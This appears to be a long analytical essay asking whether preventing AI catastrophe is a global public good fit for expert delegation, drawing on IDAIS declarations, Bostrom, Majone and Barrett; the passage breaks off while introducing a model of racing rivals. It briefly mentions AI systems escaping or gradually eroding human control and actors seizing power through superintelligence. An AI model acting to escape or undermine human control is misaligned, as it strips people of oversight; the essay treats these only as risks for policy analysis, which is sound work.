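# Is preventing AI catastrophe a universal public good that can be left to experts?

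## The argument and the terms it uses

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will cause harm on the scale of millions of deaths or worse, with human extinction as the extreme case. Several governments have responded by setting up AI safety institutes to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and to work on standards. Someone also has to judge how much risk is tolerable and when to hold a system back, and that authority could go to a parliament, a company, the voters or a panel of appointed specialists.

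One line of argument favours the specialists. It has four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm everyone, so lowering its probability benefits everyone.
2. Whatever benefits everyone and excludes no one is a public good, and providing it leaves no losers.
3. Decisions without losers turn on knowledge, so politicians may leave them to experts.
4. Therefore politicians may leave catastrophic AI risk to experts.

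Strictly speaking, the fourth claim is the conclusion, but it is numbered separately because some objections apply directly to it. No single author seems to have published the whole argument. Philosophers and computer scientists have published the first premise and the public-good half of the second. The rest, starting with the words "leaves no losers", is a reconstruction that connects the public-good claim to an older debate about regulators and central banks.

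### What kinds of catastrophe people fear

Many of the scientists who call AI safety a public good have done so through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. The first meeting took place near Oxford in October 2023. In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the participants warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and that future systems might escape human control. They added that even "aligned" systems, which do what their designers intend, could destabilise or disempower existing institutions.

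By the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the worry about misuse had become much more immediate. According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), the signatories expected people with minimal technical capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought biological misuse would follow soon after, and they still listed loss of control among the challenges ahead.

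The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the widest definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012). He defines an existential risk as one that could prematurely wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently destroy most of its potential. Under the second part of this definition, a catastrophe need not kill anyone. A stable worldwide regime that permanently blocked technological change would count, as would a very wealthy future full of machines that lack consciousness.

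### Four terms

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which no one can shut anyone else out. A streetlight is the everyday case. It shines on whoever walks past, and the second passer-by gets as much light as the first. Economists call the two properties non-rivalry and non-excludability, and since a thing can have either one without the other, there are four kinds of good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, fill in the grid with international examples:

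| | Use by one leaves less for others | Use by one leaves as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| **An owner can shut people out** | Private good: an oil reserve that crosses a border | Club good: a satellite network, an academic journal |
| **No one can shut people out** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, a low risk of world war |

A global public good benefits people in most or all countries, as the examples in the last cell do.

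A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. If two nurses each prefer the other's shift, swapping is a Pareto improvement, assuming the ward runs just as well. A public good need not be a Pareto improvement. Suppose a town puts up a streetlight and pays for it with a flat charge on every household, including one whose bedroom window the light shines into. The light is still a public good, but it is not a Pareto improvement, because that household pays the charge and sleeps worse.

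Distributive politics is conflict over who gains and who loses from a public decision. If a council closes one of its two primary schools, every taxpayer in town saves money, but the children in one neighbourhood have to walk further to school. People will argue about the closure, and expertise in school management can't determine which children should have the longer walk.

Delegation is the transfer of a public decision from elected politicians to a body that voters cannot remove. In many countries, for example, a central bank sets the interest rate that affects monthly mortgage payments, and voters cannot remove the bank's governor.

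Premises 2 and 3 depend on how these terms are connected. If preventing catastrophe is a Pareto improvement, it leaves no one worse off, so there is no distributive conflict to settle. The remaining problem is finding out what works, and delegating that to experts seems no more troubling than asking an engineer whether a bridge will hold.

### The public-good claim in print

Bostrom's 2013 paper in *Global Policy* is an early and very explicit statement of the claim. Late in the paper, Bostrom uses the term "public good" to explain why people do so little about existential risk. Safety from extinction is non-rivalrous and non-excludable, so anyone who provides it, even a large nation, captures only a small part of the benefit. Everyone therefore provides too little and hopes that others will provide more. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

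The problem is worse than usual with extinction, because most of the people who would benefit from preventing it do not exist yet. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, at least 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length lie ahead. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, would save 100 million lives in expectation. Even a world government would capture only the part of this benefit that goes to people now living. Bostrom remarks that future people would gladly pay enormous sums for a little more effort on their behalf, but there is no way to collect the money.

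This argument explains why markets and governments provide too little safety. Bostrom does not use it to show that nobody loses when they provide more, and other passages in the paper describe how people could lose. He warns that imperfect institutions could exploit talk of speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security bureaucracies or restrictions on civil liberties. In a note, he adds that global coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world population would create existential risks of its own, such as a permanent totalitarian regime. Bostrom also supposes that a majority of the world's population would come to favour mitigation after reasonable deliberation. That is well short of universal support, and it relies on public deliberation, which is nearly the opposite of delegating the decision to experts.

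The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford group where Bostrom worked, likewise argued that reducing disaster risk is a global public good, so individual nations will tend to underinvest in it.

The scientists' dialogues have used the phrase since their first meeting. The 2023 text includes the words "AI safety is a global public good" alongside a request for public and private investment and for wide sharing of safety advances. The fuller version came from the third meeting, in Venice on 6–8 September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among those present. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories begin from premise 1, that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic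 "for all of humanity". They infer that the global nature of the risks "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". From this they conclude that global governance is needed, but they don't say whether anyone would lose.

The signatories do want experts to have real power, though. Under the Venice proposals, a developer whose model passes certain capability thresholds would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could then require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment. States would still make that rule, but the signatories also want more scientific consensus on the "red lines" that no system may cross, which gives scientists a role in setting the limits as well as checking them. The signatories defend all this on grounds of safety, not on the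 grounds in premise 3, that experts may decide because no one stands to lose.

The nearest thing to that defence is in Nathan Gardels's essay about the Venice meeting, *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Gardels complains that money and national security fears have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and hopes the moral influence of "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside will correct this. Their disinterest matters because people with no stake in the outcome are the ones to trust with a decision on everyone's behalf. But Gardels asks only that they influence the people who decide, which is much less than the power to decide in their place.

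In the same month, the signatories of the Manhattan Declaration used a similar phrase with a different meaning. They hoped to foster AI itself as a global public good, as GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good* reports. Bengio co-sponsored that declaration and took part in the Venice dialogue, so one person can evidently hold both hopes. But spreading AI widely can conflict with keeping everyone safe from it when safety calls for precaution. Precaution here means any measure that lowers catastrophic risk but requires giving something up, up to and including the slowdown that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

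### What the label does well and badly

The most careful examination of the label is the 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues, sixteen authors from universities and policy groups in several countries, including China and Britain. They find the label useful in four ways. First, it gives governments an economic reason to coordinate. Second, it supports public spending, because a company bears the whole cost of its safety work but captures only part of the benefit. Third, it suggests institutions to copy from climate policy and public health. Fourth, it brings in the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "privileged group", meaning actors with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever anyone else does. A great power might enforce AI safety standards purely for its own sake and also protect the rest of the world, though several great powers doing this without talking to each other might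 speed up the race between them.

The authors are less sure what the good is. They list seven candidates, including safe and controllable systems, shared scientific knowledge, the capacity to govern AI, and human agency. They also distinguish the good from the means of producing it. A lower chance of catastrophe benefits everyone, but computing power, research money and skilled people are scarce, and a state can keep a safety technique to itself to stay ahead of a rival.

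The efforts needed to provide the good also vary. Some kinds of safety depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, as with phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Others depend on the weakest link, because a single unsafe system can do harm worldwide, wherever it is built. A third kind needs only one success, such as a method for proving that a program behaves as intended, which others can then adopt.

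They worry first that the label blurs responsibility. A handful of companies and states build frontier AI, and the moral case for holding them to account is clear. Treating safety as a duty of all humanity weakens that case.

The paper also describes a "safety-capability paradox". Research into how a model works internally can help people oversee it, but it can also help them build something more powerful and riskier. Incident reporting and shutdown mechanisms are easier to share because they add little to what a model can do, but much technical safety research is hard to separate from capability research. This complicates the Venice signatories' request that states treat safety as an area of cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities.

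The worry most relevant to premise 2 is that safety requirements may slow poorer countries' access to AI, or to the growth it brings, while the countries that lead in AI write the rules. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to climate negotiations, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industry, and which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". One answer is that safe AI could make every economy so much richer that the early losses hardly matter. Blomquist and colleagues reply that developing countries can't be expected to set aside present concerns on a promise of future abundance, since without a say now they could miss both the near-term benefits and the long-term decisions. Companies also object to giving away safety research they paid for, and they may do less of it if everyone expects them to share it.

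The paper is a conceptual analysis that ends in a research agenda, and it leaves open how far the public-good framing has ever driven collective action. It has no measurements, so it cannot show how large the losses would be. But it does describe people who would bear them, even though it takes seriously the idea that AI safety is a global public good. The literature that supplies the first half of premise 2 therefore also gives reason to doubt the second half.

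### Where the experts come in

Premises 3 and 4 come from a different literature, the political science of non-majoritarian institutions. These are public bodies, such as central banks and independent regulators, that have decision-making power but that elected officials neither sit on nor directly run. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone is the main theorist of when a democracy may rely on them. The reconstructed argument applies a rule from that debate to AI. It needs the rule because the writers who call AI safety a public good never explain why a good that everyone shares should be left to people nobody elected.

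The main reply to premise 1 is that catastrophes differ in whom they affect, and so do the protections against them. Critics can reply to premise 2 that people who all benefit from a shared good may still disagree about how much of it to buy and who should pay. The reply to premise 3 is that a decision can depend on how much risk people are willing to accept, which knowledge alone does not settle. The reply to premise 4 is that experts may be the right people to measure a risk or apply a limit without having any special claim to choose the limit.

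## Why delegation to experts is said to require that no one loses

Majone bases his theory on a distinction between three kinds of economic policy, which he sets out in *From the positive to the regulatory state* (1997). Redistribution moves resources from one group, region or country to another. Macroeconomic stabilisation tries to keep growth and employment at satisfactory levels. Regulation corrects market failures, which are cases where free exchange leaves people worse off than they need to be. Majone lists four: monopoly power, harm to outsiders (such as pollution), incomplete information and too little provision of public goods.

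The last item connects the theory to AI. If safety from catastrophe is a public good that companies and states undersupply, as Bostrom argued, then supplying more of it counts as regulation, which Majone would delegate to independent bodies.

The philosopher Andreas Follesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix criticise Majone's theory, but they explain its logic clearly. In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, they write that Majone treats the correction of market failures as a Pareto improvement. In his view, a majority vote can only make such a policy worse, because the majority will change it to suit its short-term wishes, at the expense of the minority and of its own long-term interests.

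Suppose a food agency bans a toxic dye that has an equally cheap substitute. Manufacturers switch at no cost, everyone eats safer food, and nobody has to be outvoted. Now suppose a government raises fuel tax to pay for pensions. Drivers lose what pensioners gain. The government can tell the drivers that they had the same vote as everyone else and that they can try to reverse the decision at the next election, but an unelected agency that made the same decision couldn't.

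Majone adds that voters will accept redistribution only within a fairly homogeneous political community. This is why he opposed a common European social policy, which surveys showed most citizens didn't want either. His view poses a problem for managing global risks, because the world has no common electorate. If an international safety body had to decide which countries should lose, it could not settle the question by a vote or through its expertise.

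### Promises that governments can't keep

According to premise 3, experts may decide because the decision depends on knowledge. Majone thinks knowledge is only a small part of the case for delegation. In *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems* (1998), he points out that elected politicians write very detailed tax law when they want to, and that parliaments and ministries routinely hire consultants. Delegation also spares legislators from having to agree on details and lets them avoid blame, but Majone doubts that either motive explains why European governments rarely delegated in the past and now do it so often. He thinks governments delegate mainly to make credible commitments, meaning promises that other people believe.

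Politicians hold office for a few years at a time, so they have little reason to adopt policies that will succeed only after the next election. A parliament also can't bind the next one, so a long-term policy may be reversed. People who expect a reversal change their behaviour in advance, and the policy can then fail even if the government that adopted it was sincere. A decision made by a body outside the electoral cycle is harder to reverse, so people are more likely to believe it will last.

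Majone's main example is the water or electricity company. Once a company has laid its pipes, it can't dig them up and use them elsewhere, and politicians may be tempted to please customers by forcing prices below the company's long-run costs. A company that foresees this won't lay enough pipes. Some economic historians use this problem to explain why nearly thirty American states set up utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking over from city governments that could not commit to stable rules.

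The same difficulty arises between countries. Suppose several governments agree to impose heavy fines on polluters. Each will be tempted to be lenient with its own firms, and the others will find it hard to tell if it is. The agreement is more believable if a body above them all supervises them.

The commitment argument is a better argument for an independent AI regulator than the one in premise 3. A government that only lacks knowledge can hire advisers and still make the decision itself. It needs an independent body if it doubts that it, or its successors, will still follow the advice when a domestic company is about to reach a safety limit and a foreign rival is catching up. But the argument assumes that the government has already decided what to promise, so it can't be used to decide how strict the limit should be.

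### Why the task has to be narrow

Majone also thinks delegation has a drawback. Elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency, but they "cannot transfer their own legitimacy". The agency has to earn legitimacy by giving reasons for its decisions, submitting to review by courts and, above all, achieving what legislators set it up to achieve.

That last requirement is why the task has to be narrow. If an agency has one specific objective, outsiders can see whether it has succeeded. When an agency has several conflicting objectives, its officials can excuse failure at one by pointing to another, and they also have to decide which matters most.

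Even a narrow task can have wide effects. A pollution rule may close factories, and a ruling on a merger may reshape an industry. When such spillovers are large, Majone writes, "value conflicts ensue which only electorally accountable policy-makers should resolve". He therefore wants elected politicians to be able to overrule an agency, openly and with some political damage to themselves. His model is German merger law, which lets companies apply to the economics minister if the Federal Cartel Office blocks their merger. The minister must weigh the merger's advantages to the whole economy against the Cartel Office's findings and obtain the opinion of another independent body. Ministers rarely overrule the Cartel Office.

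Majone sorted tasks in principle by whether a policy creates losers, but in practice he expected regulation to create some, and he relied on procedure and political override to deal with them. *Abandon Accountability*, a critical account of his work from the Jean Monnet Center at New York University, lists the safeguards he proposed in his 1996 book *Regulating Europe*. One is due process, to ensure fairness among the "inevitable losers" from regulatory decisions.

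### A model of who works harder

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, a 2007 paper by the economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini, compares the motives of the two kinds of official. In its model, a politician wants to be re-elected and a top bureaucrat wants to look talented, because a reputation for talent brings good jobs or simply pride.

The result of a policy, *y*, is the sum of three things:

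*y* = ability + effort + luck

Everyone sees *y*, but no one can see how much of it came from each part. Officials choose their effort before they know how able they will prove to be at the task. Call the variance of ability *V* (how much officials differ in their talent for the task) and the variance of luck *N*. Each official works until the cost of a little more effort equals the reward for it. If a reputation for talent and a term of office are each worth one unit, the rewards for a little more effort are:

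- for the bureaucrat, *V* / (*V* + *N*)
- for the politician, 1 / √(2π(*V* + *N*))

The bureaucrat's formula is the share of a good result that observers will put down to talent. If officials differ greatly in talent, a good result is strong evidence of it, so the bureaucrat works hard to produce one. The politician only has to do well enough to beat the average challenger, and anything beyond that is wasted. When results vary widely, a little more effort is unlikely to decide the election, so the politician works less. Some invented numbers show the effect:

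| Task | *V* | *N* | Bureaucrat's reward for effort | Politician's reward for effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Difficult | 4 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Difficult, with results mostly due to luck | 4 | 400 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The first two rows illustrate the main result. Politicians do better at tasks that anyone could manage with enough effort, and bureaucrats do better at tasks where talent is uncertain and important. This gives premise 3 some support, although the bureaucrats in the model do better because they have more to gain from seeming talented, not because they are more talented than the politicians.

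The third row is closer to preventing catastrophe. A year without a disaster is very weak evidence that a safety regulator is good at the job, since there would probably have been none anyway. In that case, neither official has much reason to try. Alesina and Tabellini suggest that a bureaucrat's professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can. That would help, but the peers would need to judge something other than the absence of catastrophe, such as whether the regulator's tests catch deliberately planted faults in a model.

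### Splitting a cake

Alesina and Tabellini then let the official divide the result among three voters. A politician needs two votes, so he gives two voters half each and the third nothing. He can also work less, because the third voter's share helps to keep the other two happy. Observers judge a bureaucrat by the total result, however it is divided, so the bureaucrat works as hard as before.

Suppose voters must choose a politician or a bureaucrat to divide a cake worth 6 into three shares, before they know which share they will get. The politician hands out 3, 3 and 0. A bureaucrat told to divide it equally hands out 2, 2 and 2, which is the same on average and much safer. But a bureaucrat without instructions might hand out 6, 0 and 0, so cautious voters could prefer the politician, who at least has to look after a majority.

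This challenges Majone's division, because it means that experts could handle redistribution too, provided legislators can define a fair split in advance and trust the experts to apply it. Alesina and Tabellini give an example from India, where one commission of independent officials and another that included politicians both distributed money among the states. The economist Stuti Khemani found that the independent commission's transfers fitted the stated aims of fairness better. Alesina and Tabellini seem to have changed their minds. In the abstract of a 2003 draft, they listed redistributive conflict among large groups of voters as a reason to prefer politicians, but in the published paper they call the answer ambiguous. They also explain that such delegation is rare, whatever voters would prefer, because politicians build winning coalitions by handing out benefits and don't want to give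 that up.

The sequel, *Bureaucrats or politicians? Part II* (2008), covers officials with several tasks. Bureaucrats do better where politicians would be short-sighted or where vested interests have a lot at stake. Politicians do better where no one is sure what the public wants or where compensating the losers is important. An earlier draft of the joint work adds that politicians have the advantage when circumstances can change quickly.

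Catastrophic AI risk has features from both lists. The benefits of precaution come late and the companies have enormous sums at stake, which favours bureaucrats. But the technology changes by the month, few people have settled views about it, and some of those who lose from precaution may deserve compensation, which favours politicians. We can't tell from the model which considerations weigh more, and it leaves out officials who simply care about the outcome.

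In his book *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes a test that is easier to apply. He thinks legislators should give a task to an independent agency only if they can specify the goal, society's preferences about it are reasonably settled, politicians would have trouble sticking to it, and the agency's tools can be expected to work. The agency also should not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values. Because this rules out only big choices, a policy can have losers as long as the agency doesn't make the major decisions about who they will be.

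### Does any regulation have no losers?

Follesdal and Hix accept Majone's principle. If a policy reliably makes no one worse off, they say, there may be good reason to keep it away from ordinary majority politics. They deny that much European regulation is like that, and they arrange policies along a continuum:

- **Mostly efficient:** court rulings on property rights, and safety standards for consumer products. There are few correct answers, and lawmakers largely settled who bears the burdens when they wrote the standards.
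- **In between:** interest rates and competition policy. The case for independence here is about trustworthiness, and there may be emergencies in which acting at once is worth some loss of trust.
- **Efficient, but with clear losers:** most rules for the single European market. Opening a market hurts firms that used to have it to themselves, and limits on factory emissions hurt the factories' owners.
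- **Mostly redistributive:** spending on farmers, poor regions and research.

Majone can reply that he has already provided for spillovers through fair procedure and political override. That works if regulation only occasionally causes large losses. If most regulation causes them, politicians will have to step in so often that the agency is no longer independent and its promises are no longer credible. The disagreement therefore depends on how common large losses are. Follesdal and Hix support their side with examples of who loses, but they don't measure how much.

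Follesdal and Hix's other objection would hold even if nobody lost. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, the second scholar they criticize, argues that isolating some officials from elections can make policy more representative, since narrow interests capture elections more easily than they capture regulators or courts. He adds that voters don't care enough about most European regulation to want a say in it. Follesdal and Hix answer that voters come to care about an issue, and work out what they want, partly because rival parties argue about it in public. If no party presents an alternative, voters' silence is weak evidence that they don't care. Experts who try to give people what they want may therefore be serving preferences that a proper public argument would have changed.

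They also dispute the claim about capture, because firms heavily lobby the agencies that regulate them. Even if today's officials are wise and benevolent, their successors may not be.

This objection matters for AI because Bostrom's claim about majority support was also about what people would think after deliberation. If the public has not debated the question, experts can only guess how the debate would have ended.

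### Many efficient outcomes

Another objection is that "efficient" rarely describes just one policy. Bennett (2020), in *The choice of efficiencies and the necessity of politics*, imagines that three large power plants can produce as much electricity as ten small ones and cost 20% less to run. A country with ten plants has enough competition to keep prices close to costs, while having only three lowers costs but lets the owners charge more. Regulators could cap their prices, but that would tempt the owners to cut corners elsewhere.

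Both arrangements can be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no one can gain from a change unless someone else loses. But they benefit different people, and efficiency gives no reason to choose one over the other. An engineer can report what each plant would cost, but choosing between the owners and the customers is a political decision, even though each option may be better for everyone than having no electricity.

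A defender of delegation can answer that legislators should make this choice first and leave the rest to the agency. Bennett, who is mainly criticising proposals to write free-market rules into constitutions, describes a dilemma that also applies here. Precise instructions go out of date as technology changes, as happened when cars overtook railways, while vague ones last longer but leave the political choice to unelected officials. Legislators can avoid both problems only by revisiting the instructions regularly, which they would have to do often for frontier AI.

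### The test case of central banks

Central banks are the most familiar example of successful delegation, and they are independent because of a commitment problem. A government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to let prices rise before an election to create jobs. Workers and firms who expect this raise their wages and prices in advance, so inflation rises without creating jobs. Alesina and Tabellini credit the economist Kenneth Rogoff with showing, in 1985, that an independent central banker with a strong dislike of inflation could leave society better off.

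Yet a change in interest rates leaves some people better off and others worse off. If rates rise by one percentage point, a household with a variable-rate mortgage of £200,000 pays about £2,000 more a year, while a retired couple with £50,000 in savings may earn £500 more.

The effects became more controversial after the financial crisis of 2008, when the Bank of England created money to buy government bonds, which pushed up the prices of shares and bonds. In a report to members of parliament, *The Distributional Effects of Asset Purchases* (2012), the Bank acknowledged that the gains in wealth were very uneven, because the top 5% of households held 40% of the financial assets that people owned outside pension funds. It argued that most people would still have been worse off without the purchases, because growth would have been lower and unemployment higher. That is a strong defence of the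 policy, but it allows that some people may have lost from it.

Defenders of central banks can also say that these are side effects of a goal that legislators chose. In Britain, as Alesina and Tabellini note, politicians set the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rates to meet it. If parliament dislikes how those rates affect savers or borrowers, it can change taxes, benefits or the target. This reply is convincing when the agency has only one tool, but less so when officials can choose among several that would meet the target equally well while hurting different people.

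The case for delegation is weaker still for the European Central Bank. Majone observes that European countries disagreed too much about inflation for their governments to set the bank a precise target, and that only a unanimous change to the treaty could alter its status. The bank therefore got more independence than any national central bank, even though preferences about inflation were less settled. Majone thought its accountability was unsatisfactory. Governments could easily give an international AI regulator similarly wide discretion because they can't agree on how much risk to accept.

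Democracies do, then, delegate tasks that have losers. The requirement that no one loses is too strict to describe what they do, and neither Majone nor Tucker holds to it in practice. On the more defensible version of the theory, legislators may delegate a task if it meets these conditions:

1. Legislators can state the goal precisely enough for outsiders to tell whether the agency has met it.
2. The public has had a chance to argue about the goal, and its preferences are reasonably settled.
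3. Politicians would be tempted to abandon the goal for short-term reasons.
4. The work requires unusual ability, and other specialists can judge how well the agency does it.
5. Legislators, and not the agency, make the major decisions about who bears the losses.
6. Elected politicians can overrule the agency, but only openly and at some political cost.

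## Which catastrophes harm everyone and which protections reach everyone

How much politicians would have to settle before handing AI risk to an agency depends partly on whether everyone would lose from a catastrophe. Premise 1 is that everyone would. But "an AI catastrophe" can mean several events, some of which would leave a few people better off.

### Five catastrophes

Human extinction is the catastrophe that most clearly harms everyone. It would kill the people who built and profited from the AI system along with everyone else, and neither money nor citizenship would save anyone. The legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that a threat to all humanity engages the right to life in international human rights law, so states already have a duty to regulate AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty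 is no excuse for postponing measures against grave and irreversible harm. But some people would lose more than others. A newborn would lose a whole lifetime, while a dying patient would lose a few weeks and might reasonably accept some risk for an AI-designed drug that arrives in time.

A pandemic could reach every country but hurt some more than others. Suppose AI helps a terrorist group make a virus that infects 30% of the people in two countries. In one, the hospitals cope and 0.2% of the infected die, which is 600 deaths per million inhabitants. In the other, the hospitals run out of oxygen and 1% of the infected die, which is 3,000 deaths per million, five times as many. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is familiar. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett noted that measles still killed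 about 750,000 children a year, although a vaccine had existed for decades.

A cyberattack on infrastructure may do most of its damage inside one country. If attackers use AI to shut down a national grid for a week, a hospital with its own generators copes better than a clinic without them, and people abroad may hardly notice. The attackers gain a ransom or a military advantage. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that preventing such attacks requires international cooperation on norms and enforcement. That seems right, but a government that uses cyberattacks against its enemies has a reason to keep those norms weak.

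A seizure of power has winners by definition. An essay from AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI, discusses what might happen if governments controlled the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. Leaders might capture the benefits for their own country or political allies, either by building favourable values into the system or by controlling it directly. A company could try the same thing. Preventing such a seizure would help nearly everyone else, but it would not be a Pareto improvement, because the would-be rulers would be worse off.

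A defender of premise 1 can fairly reply that nobody has a right to that prize, just as a burglar has no right to complain about a better lock. But this reply is a judgement about whose losses count, and people will also disagree about who the burglar is. American and Chinese officials may fear each other's governments, while a citizen of either country may fear her own. She might well consider a national agency that decides who can run the most powerful models part of the danger.

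Gradual loss of human control is the hardest case to classify, because most of the steps towards it benefit somebody. Banks might hand their lending decisions to AI systems, and ministries might then hand over their budgets, because the systems do the work better and more cheaply. Customers and shareholders would gain for years. Eventually people would be unable to take the decisions back, because nobody would know how to make them and any institution that tried would fall behind its competitors.

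Blomquist and colleagues suggest treating human agency as a universal good whose loss would affect everyone. But they leave open how the threats to it differ between richer and poorer countries, and people who have never had much say over their government may have less to lose. In a review of Barrett's later book, *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) writes that the public-good idea is attractive because everyone can recognise certain outcomes as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. We should therefore not extend it to outcomes that people don't want but some moral theory says they should. Safety from extinction easily passes this test, but keeping decisions in human hands might not, because some people would rather have well-run public services than human-run ones.

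### Protections that an owner can withhold

People who face the same danger may not get the same protection. Published safety research comes closest to protecting everyone. If a laboratory publishes a method for detecting deception in AI models, any developer can use it without limiting anyone else's use. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project to fund such research collectively.

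The project would need exceptional computing power, skilled engineers and access to companies' models. Under the proposal, AI companies, civil society groups and governments such as those of the US and Britain would lead at first, with broad membership coming later. The founders would choose the research questions, although everyone could read the findings.

Published research also protects people only if developers apply it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, but developers lacked sufficient incentives and accountability. If a careless company supplies most of a country's AI, people there benefit little from the research, even if it is freely available.

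Early access to a powerful model is different, because the model's owner decides who gets it. Suppose a new model finds security flaws in software much faster than people can, and its developer gives a hundred organisations two months to use it on their own systems before anyone else. A bank on the list repairs its flaws before criminals get hold of a similar model, but a bank that isn't on the list still has its flaws when they do. Early access is therefore a club good, or a private good if the developer is so short of computing power that each organisation's use leaves less for the others. If the first bank finds a flaw in a widely used program and the program's makers publish a repair, everyone who installs the repair benefits too. But repairing the bank's own payment system mainly protects its customers.

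The developer can't solve this by putting everyone on the list, because the arrangement is safe only if it keeps criminals out. So somebody has to decide who counts as a trustworthy defender, and some people lose out from that decision even if everyone except the criminals is glad that the criminals have to wait.

Law and policy, as well as the good itself, often affect whether an owner can shut people out. Barrett's example is a fishery, which is open to all until a government introduces licences. Companies can likewise restrict access to safety knowledge by patenting it or keeping it secret. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries might share some advances selectively to protect legitimate security interests.

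Countries may also choose protection that they can keep for themselves, as Barrett argues about bioterrorism. A country that works to prevent attacks protects everyone but gets only a fraction of the benefit, and it can't rely on other countries to be equally careful. It will probably spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines, which protect whoever owns them.

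### Whose efforts determine the supply

Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), sorts global public goods by whose efforts determine how much of the good the world gets. Three of his types are the ones that Blomquist and colleagues apply to AI safety:

| Type | How much the world gets | Barrett's examples | A comparable AI safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single best effort** | As much as the best supplier provides | Vaccine research, asteroid defence | A way to prove that a model will behave as intended |
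| **Weakest link** | As much as the worst supplier provides | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | Stopping thieves from copying dangerous models |
| **Aggregate effort** | The total of what everyone provides | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Slowing the whole industry's riskiest research |

The first type gives power to whoever can pay. According to Barrett's 2006 chapter, the country that gains most from the good has a reason to buy it alone if its own benefit is greater than the full cost. Suppose three countries value a safety breakthrough at 8, 5 and 2. If it costs 6, the first country pays and the other two benefit for free. If it costs 12, no country will pay alone, although the three together would gain 15.

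A country that pays for protection alone also decides which protection to fund. An American charity paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines with American children in mind, and other countries benefited later. Diseases that mostly affect poor countries attracted much less research. A government or company that funds a breakthrough in AI safety will likewise tend to aim it at its own systems and the failures that worry it most. AI Impacts expects that governments in charge of AI development would make a substantial attempt to solve the technical problems, but only if they weren't racing each other.

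With a weakest-link good, the least careful participant sets the level of protection for everyone. Suppose five companies have models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and we score their security out of ten. Four score 9 and one scores 2. A thief will target the weakest company, so the world's protection is 2, and raising a 9 to a 10 doesn't improve it. The weak company, or its government, can demand money or concessions in return for improving. Anomaly sees a hopeful side to this dependence, because it gives every nation a reason to support the development and stability of all the others. It also gives strong states a reason to impose inspections or sanctions on countries that never agreed to the standard.

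Many safety measures are a milder version of this type, which Arce and Sandler call "weaker-link" goods in *Transnational public goods* (2001). The smallest effort matters most, but larger ones still help. Computer viruses are one of their examples. A badly protected network lets a virus in, but well-protected networks can still slow its spread.

When the outcome depends on everyone's combined contributions, the largest contributors hold the power. As Anomaly notes, the world can limit climate change without Monaco. If AI risk depends on how fast the industry as a whole advances, a few companies and the states that host them control nearly all of that risk, and most countries must accept whatever those few agree on. One participant's caution can also lead others to do more harm. When some countries restrict pollution, polluting industries may move to countries that don't, and Blomquist and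 colleagues fear that AI developers will do the same.

A world government could in theory overcome these difficulties by forcing everyone to contribute. Barrett wants more global public goods, but doubts that a world government would be an improvement. "There is no collective preference", he writes, so it would inevitably favour some groups over others. The same worry applies, on a smaller scale, to an international safety agency with wide discretion.

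Two further types in Barrett's book are coordination goods, which come from everyone using the same standard, and mutual-restraint goods, which come from countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. AI Impacts classes protection against a seizure of power as a mutual-restraint good. Restraint needs no shared funding, but it is hard to enforce because each country would like the others to hold back while it carries on.

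### Why rivals may race when they share the risk

It might seem that restraint should be easy when the disaster would ruin the winner too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to show why it may not be. Two countries are each able to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the mental work that people can. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let:

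- *V* be the value of the AI if it works safely
- *S* be the follower's share of that value
- *p* be the probability that the AI is safe
- *D* be the cost of a disaster to each country
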